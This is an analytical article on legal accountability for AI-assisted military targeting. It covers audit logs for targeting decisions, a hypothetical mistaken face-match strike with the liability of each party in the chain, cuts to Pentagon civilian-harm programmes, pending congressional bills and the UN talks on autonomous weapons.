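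The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and ran Maven, has taken a small step towards keeping records of AI use. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in 2025 that it used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. He added, "We want to use it for everything, not just targeting."

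A label like this shows the first reader where a product came from, but it may not reach the people who approve a strike. If an analyst copies a location from a labelled report into a target file, the file will lack the label unless someone copies that too. Software could automatically attach the label to the location and keep it attached through to the strike report. As AI becomes routine, the label will also have to describe what the AI did, because a warning that appears on nearly every document will be easy to ignore.

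### Secrecy, cost and speed

Armies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret, since an enemy who learned that image software had found his hidden launchers would probably change their camouflage. But an army can still keep a log and restrict who sees it. Investigators with security clearance could read it, and the public could get yearly totals or a delayed answer about a particular death. The Pentagon's instruction already requires harm assessments for secret operations. Within weeks of the attack, Moore volunteered that AI had helped with more than 85 strikes, so Central Command evidently didn't think that was too dangerous to reveal. When reporters asked about a civilian who had died, Central Command was much less certain about whether AI had been used.

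An army can protect a secret log from tampering without publishing it. A program can turn each entry into a short code called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the entry. Each new entry includes the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The army could give the latest hash to a congressional committee every evening. The committee couldn't read the log from it, but an inspector could later recalculate the hashes and see whether anyone had rewritten the entries. The hashes wouldn't reveal events that nobody had logged.

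Storing the records would cost very little. Ten megabytes of images and text for each of the roughly 13,000 targets in the Iran war would total about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Adding an hour of video for each target, at 2 gigabytes an hour, would bring the total to about 26 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. It would cost more to connect systems from different companies so that a target keeps the same number in all of them, especially where the databases are decades old.

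People also have to read the records. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 permanent staff to nine by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Thai news site Thairath. Its staff wouldn't need to study 13,000 files, since most questions would concern strikes with reports of civilian harm. A good log might save them work, because they could look up how a target was chosen without tracking down analysts who had moved to other posts.

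Speed is a weaker objection to recording anything that software can log by itself. Saving a score, a model version or the time an analyst spends on a file doesn't slow the analyst down, but writing down a reason for approving the target does. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 targets would take a little over eight hours of work, which is manageable when split among dozens of staff planning an attack on fixed sites.

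Recording the reasons for a strike is harder when a launcher is about to fire and the order goes out over the radio. The unit could record its reasons afterwards, as doctors often do after an emergency. An investigator should trust these records less than notes made at the time, because the people writing them may already know whom the missile hit.

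## Who can be held responsible for an unlawful AI-assisted strike

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist looks like a wanted militia commander. A drone films him walking home, and facial recognition software gives his face a similarity score of 0.83 against the commander's photograph, just above the match threshold of 0.80. An analyst accepts the match after 15 seconds and writes "identity confirmed by biometrics" in the file. A colonel reads that line and approves a strike, which kills the pharmacist and two neighbours. The commander's phone was in another town all evening. Checking the phone's location would have taken ten minutes, and there was no reason to hurry.

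Before the mistake, the army's engineers had tested the software on drone video and found that one match in five was wrong at this threshold. A general had read their report, along with complaints about earlier mistakes, and kept the software in use without requiring a phone check. The company that made the software advertised 99 per cent accuracy, a figure based on passport-style photographs.

The strike was unlawful because the army skipped an easy check, but that doesn't automatically make anyone a war criminal. A state can breach the law of war through carelessness, but a war crime usually requires a guilty state of mind, and here the relevant knowledge was split among several people.

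### The analyst and the colonel

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), most war crimes require intent and knowledge. To convict the analyst of intentionally attacking a civilian, a prosecutor would have to disprove her claim that she thought the pharmacist was the militia commander. An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means she lacked the required intent or knowledge.

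Some courts will convict for recklessness, which means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without good reason. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this standard in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The tribunal ruled that negligence, where a person should have seen the risk but didn't, was not enough.

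The analyst's case would therefore depend on whether she knew about the one-in-five error rate. If her screen showed only the word "match", she may not have known. AI makes proof harder here, because a confident-looking result supports her claim that she acted honestly. But a good audit trail could help the prosecutor by showing the 15 seconds and whether she opened the stored photograph. The software makes no legal difference if she noticed that the man in the video lacked the commander's scar and accepted the match anyway.

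She could also face the lesser charge of dereliction of duty. Under American military law, negligence is enough for this charge, so a court martial could convict her of skipping a check that her orders required. If her orders allowed a 15-second review, she may not have neglected any duty.

Courts judge a commander on the facts as they appeared to him at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to advance.

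The colonel saw the word "confirmed" and no score. Gary Corn, the former military lawyer, told Lyngaas that a commander or his advisers have to know where intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. By that standard, the colonel should have asked where the confirmation came from. If a lawyer had shown him the engineers' test and he had still gone ahead, he would have known that he had a one in five chance of killing the wrong man and ten minutes to check. A prosecutor would then have a strong case for recklessness. Without such a warning, the colonel was probably only negligent.

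A court might need an expert to explain what the score of 0.83 meant, and the colonel could reply that he had approved 200 earlier matches without hearing of a mistake. The use of AI would not change his duty to consider the two neighbours.

People often go unpunished for mistaken strikes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Staff had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken him for a bomber. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

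### The general

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of crimes that his subordinates commit. A prosecutor must show that he had effective control over them, that he knew or should have known about the crimes, and that he didn't take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. "Should have known" is the ICC's test for military commanders. Other tribunals have set a stricter test, requiring that the superior had information that put him on notice.

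The general knew the most about the bad matches, but he could escape this charge because he had left everyone below him ignorant. Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. The analyst and the colonel may both have made honest mistakes, and software can't commit a crime. An out-of-date paper file could produce the same result, but it is more likely with AI because error rates come from tests that headquarters may see and the people at the screens may not.

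A prosecutor could instead charge the general over his own decision to keep using the software. The colonel accepted a 20 per cent risk that one strike would hit the wrong person. If the general expected the software to lead to 100 such strikes, he could expect about 20 to hit the wrong person, and the chance that all 100 would be right was practically zero. Even if only one match in 20 was wrong, the chance of 100 correct strikes would be less than 1 per cent. The ICC's definition of intent includes awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events, which arguably fits the general better than the colonel.

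His lawyer would raise the serious objection that any general who orders a large bombing campaign can be almost certain that some bombs will hit the wrong building.

 

The difference is that a ten-minute phone check would have prevented most of the general's mistakes, and he chose not to require it.

### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war and owes compensation when they break the law of war. The pharmacist's family would need to show that the army carried out the strike and skipped a feasible check, but they would not need to prove what the analyst or the colonel was thinking.

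Using AI does not change whose act the strike was, because soldiers used the software just as they used the drone. But it can make the breach harder to prove. The UN-backed mission reached its conclusion about Minab without any American account, partly because anyone could see that the building was a school. A false face match leaves outsiders no comparable evidence, so the family would need the army's files to prove it.

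Anyone bringing a claim over an unlawful strike would also need a court that will hear it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its authority, and national courts usually refuse to judge a foreign state's military operations. American courts are also reluctant to hear claims about combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, some of the victims' families sued the United States and the companies behind the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992. In 1996, the US settled a separate case that Iran had brought. It did not admit liability but agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died.

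### The company

The ICC can try individuals but not companies. An executive could face a charge of aiding a war crime, but the court's statute requires that the help was given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The Yugoslav tribunal convicted people who knowingly gave substantial help, even without that purpose. Under both tests, someone must have committed a crime. If the analyst and the colonel made an honest mistake, the executive did not aid a crime.

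The family could bring a product claim without proving a war crime. They would argue that the software was defective, or that the company failed to warn that the software did much worse on drone video. In the US, the obstacles include the Vincennes ruling and a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*. *Boyle* protects military contractors from claims about a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. A company that hid bad test results would lose that protection, but the Vincennes ruling could still defeat the claim.

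Adjustable software gives a supplier more ways to shift the blame. The company could point out that the army chose the threshold and fed in unsuitable images, much as Palantir has said that it isn't responsible for the quality of the Pentagon's data. Human Rights Watch lists licensing and contracts among the obstacles to accountability for military AI. But if the company lied to the army about its tests, the government could sue it for fraud, just as it could sue a firm that sold faulty body armour.

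### Is there a responsibility gap?

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) traces the term "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Drinkall uses the term for the worry that when people and AI share a task, it can be unclear who is responsible.

Responsible Statecraft argues that nobody can enforce the laws of war when an officer approves a strike suggested by a neural network. The magazine says these laws assume that whoever orders an attack can explain the facts that made the target lawful, but the officer can report only the network's score, not the reasons for it.

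Timing is another problem, which Laurie Blank calls "temporal accountability collapse". Suppose a contractor trained the face matcher five years before the strike, using few faces from the pharmacist's region. She had never heard of him or the war in which he died. The criminal tests depend on what a person knew or intended about an attack, and she knew of none. By the time he died, she may have changed jobs and left no record of why she chose those photographs.

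Blank is right that the contractor will hardly ever be criminally liable. But the contractor's mistake could kill someone only because other people later decided to use the software on drone video, set the threshold at 0.80 and ignored the test. They made those decisions much closer to the strike, when they could still have prevented it. Long delays between a mistake and a strike also occur without machine learning. The database entry that put the school in Minab on a target list had been wrong for at least a decade.

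The usual view is that people are responsible for their decision to rely on a tool. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that command, state and individual criminal responsibility all apply whether or not an army uses AI, though it accepts that AI may make them harder to enforce. An officer can't inspect an informant's mind or a neural network, but he can ask how often the informant or the software has been right. If nobody can tell him, he is at fault if he orders a killing based on that source alone.

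The general knew the error rate, the analyst knew how little she had checked, and the company knew which photographs its 99 per cent figure was based on. This is a good answer to the claim that opaque software leaves nobody to blame. Securing a conviction is harder, because each of them knew only part of this. One person who knew all of it and still ordered the strike would look reckless, but what each of them knew may not be enough to convict any of them.

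An army could close much of this gap by displaying the tested error rate next to every match. Anyone who approved a strike would then know the risk and couldn't later claim otherwise. Responsible Statecraft instead proposes a treaty that makes someone liable for civilian harm caused by AI. If that liability fell on states, families could receive compensation without proving anyone's state of mind. As was true before AI, some deaths would still involve no crime, such as when an officer makes every available check and they all give wrong results.

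### American rules and inquiries

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets and point them out to an operator, so the directive covers some software that suggests targets. But Maven serves many different weapons and may not count as part of any of them, in which case the directive doesn't apply to it. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review that the directive requires for most autonomous ones.

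Pentagon policy separately requires lawyers to review new weapons, but it is similarly doubtful whether that requirement covers targeting software. Even careful lawyers might approve face-matching software for checkpoints without considering that someone might later decide to use it from a drone.

If a strike may have been unlawful, commanders can order an administrative investigation or refer the case to criminal investigators. These inquiries depend heavily on military lawyers, who also advise commanders before an attack. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has fired the military's top lawyers. Their successors may give the same advice, but they have reason to worry about saying things Hegseth dislikes.

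The Foreign Claims Act compensates foreigners for damage by US forces but excludes damage from combat. A family that can't sue may still receive a condolence payment, which is not an admission of legal fault. A law passed in 2019 let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on these payments. An apology may also come without an explanation, as in the two-line letter to Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family.

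### Cuts to civilian protection

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. That month, senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Defense Secretary Hegseth hadn't announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped funding a database on civilian harm, ended the steering committee's meetings and lost or reassigned many of the programme's staff.

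Before the cuts, fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were mainly responsible for which actions. None of the plan's 11 objectives was complete by the September 2025 deadline.

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Pentagon's policy chief refused to draw up a plan for complying with the law, so the inspector general's recommendation remains unresolved.

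According to The Intercept (2026), a former Pentagon harm-assessment chief called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security also questions the inspector general's political independence, since Trump dismissed the previous one. If the office softened its findings, the situation is worse than the report suggests.

The cuts affect what investigators can find out. On the day the report came out, the commander of the Iran war said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The defunded database could have helped. The Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up harm assessments, according to The Intercept (2026). It might help a small staff clear a backlog, but if it summarises the same target file that misled the colonel, it may repeat "identity confirmed by biometrics" as fact.

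### Congress

The House and Senate have both drafted rules for decision-support systems as part of the annual defence bill. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to such systems and require the Pentagon to make them auditable. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the extension would be a "big change". The Senate's draft requires "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", meaning that a commander or operator can supervise and stop the system, ensure that its use is lawful, and understand the context. It would also train staff to question and override AI output, and create a repository of AI failures.

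The repository might miss the pharmacist's case. The software was set to report any score above 0.80 and did so correctly, so an engineer might see no failure to record. Just Security points out that few of the Senate bills behind the draft require reports on civilian harm or on people trusting software too much. One of them, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require an accountable commander to be named for each attack or class of attacks, though a prosecutor would still have to prove what that commander knew. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make that easier to prove by requiring the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions.

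None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate failed to start debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate still hadn't passed a version by mid-November, The New Arab's *What is Section 219, the new US-Israel defence cooperation bill?* reports. The bills lapse if Congress doesn't finish work on them before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Smith to lead the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed its Senate counterpart. The Senate's human-responsibility section draws on a bill Reed co-wrote, so the idea would probably return if the current bills lapsed.

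On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), explicitly included decision-support systems and listed witnesses from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, among others. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission can publicise a problem but cannot write legislation, and the witness list included nobody from the Pentagon.

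### Israel's procedures

In Israel, a fact-finding body under the army's General Staff gathers evidence about strikes that may have gone wrong. It passes the evidence to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The attorney general can review that decision, and the Supreme Court can hear a challenge to it. The Military Advocate General's staff also advise commanders on targeting, so the office may have to investigate a strike that followed its own advice. American military lawyers have a similar double role.

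The Israeli army can discipline its officers quickly. In April 2024, its drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, whom officers had mistaken for Hamas gunmen. Within days, the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders for breaking its rules.

That kind of inquiry works best when somebody has broken a rule. The officers who described approving Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds said the army had allowed it. If so, an investigator looking for departures from procedure might find none. Senior commanders would have decided to allow such quick approvals, and an inquiry into a single strike may never examine that decision.

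Compensation is even harder to get in Israel than in the US. A 2012 amendment lets Israel bar claims from residents of territory the government has declared hostile, and in 2022 the Supreme Court upheld its use against people in Gaza.

Israeli officers could be prosecuted at the International Criminal Court (ICC) over strikes in Gaza, a risk that Americans who fought in Iran largely don't face. Israel, the US and Iran don't belong to the court, but Palestine does, so the court claims authority over crimes in Gaza. The ICC is supposed to step in only when a state is unwilling or unable to investigate properly, which gives Israel a reason to show that its own procedures work.

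### International rules

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked out possible elements of a new instrument and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

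The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Decisions need consensus, so any one of the 128 member states can block them.

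Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because states have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, but those opposed to a binding treaty can still block one in 2028. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly can act by majority, but it can't impose a treaty on states that refuse to join it.

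Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the talks concern autonomous weapons. An agreement would probably not cover the pharmacist's death, because the colonel approved that strike. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could give armies a reason to add an approval step that changes only the system's legal category. The drafters could reduce that incentive by defining what a person must know and be able to do before an approval counts.

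Decision-support systems come under a separate and less advanced UN process. General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its call for a moratorium. Governments have also signed several non-binding political declarations on responsible military AI. Human Rights Watch objects that their vague language of "responsibility" can obscure states' existing duties. It wants future talks to specify what the duty to take precautions requires when an army uses AI, and to give victims an accessible way to seek a remedy.
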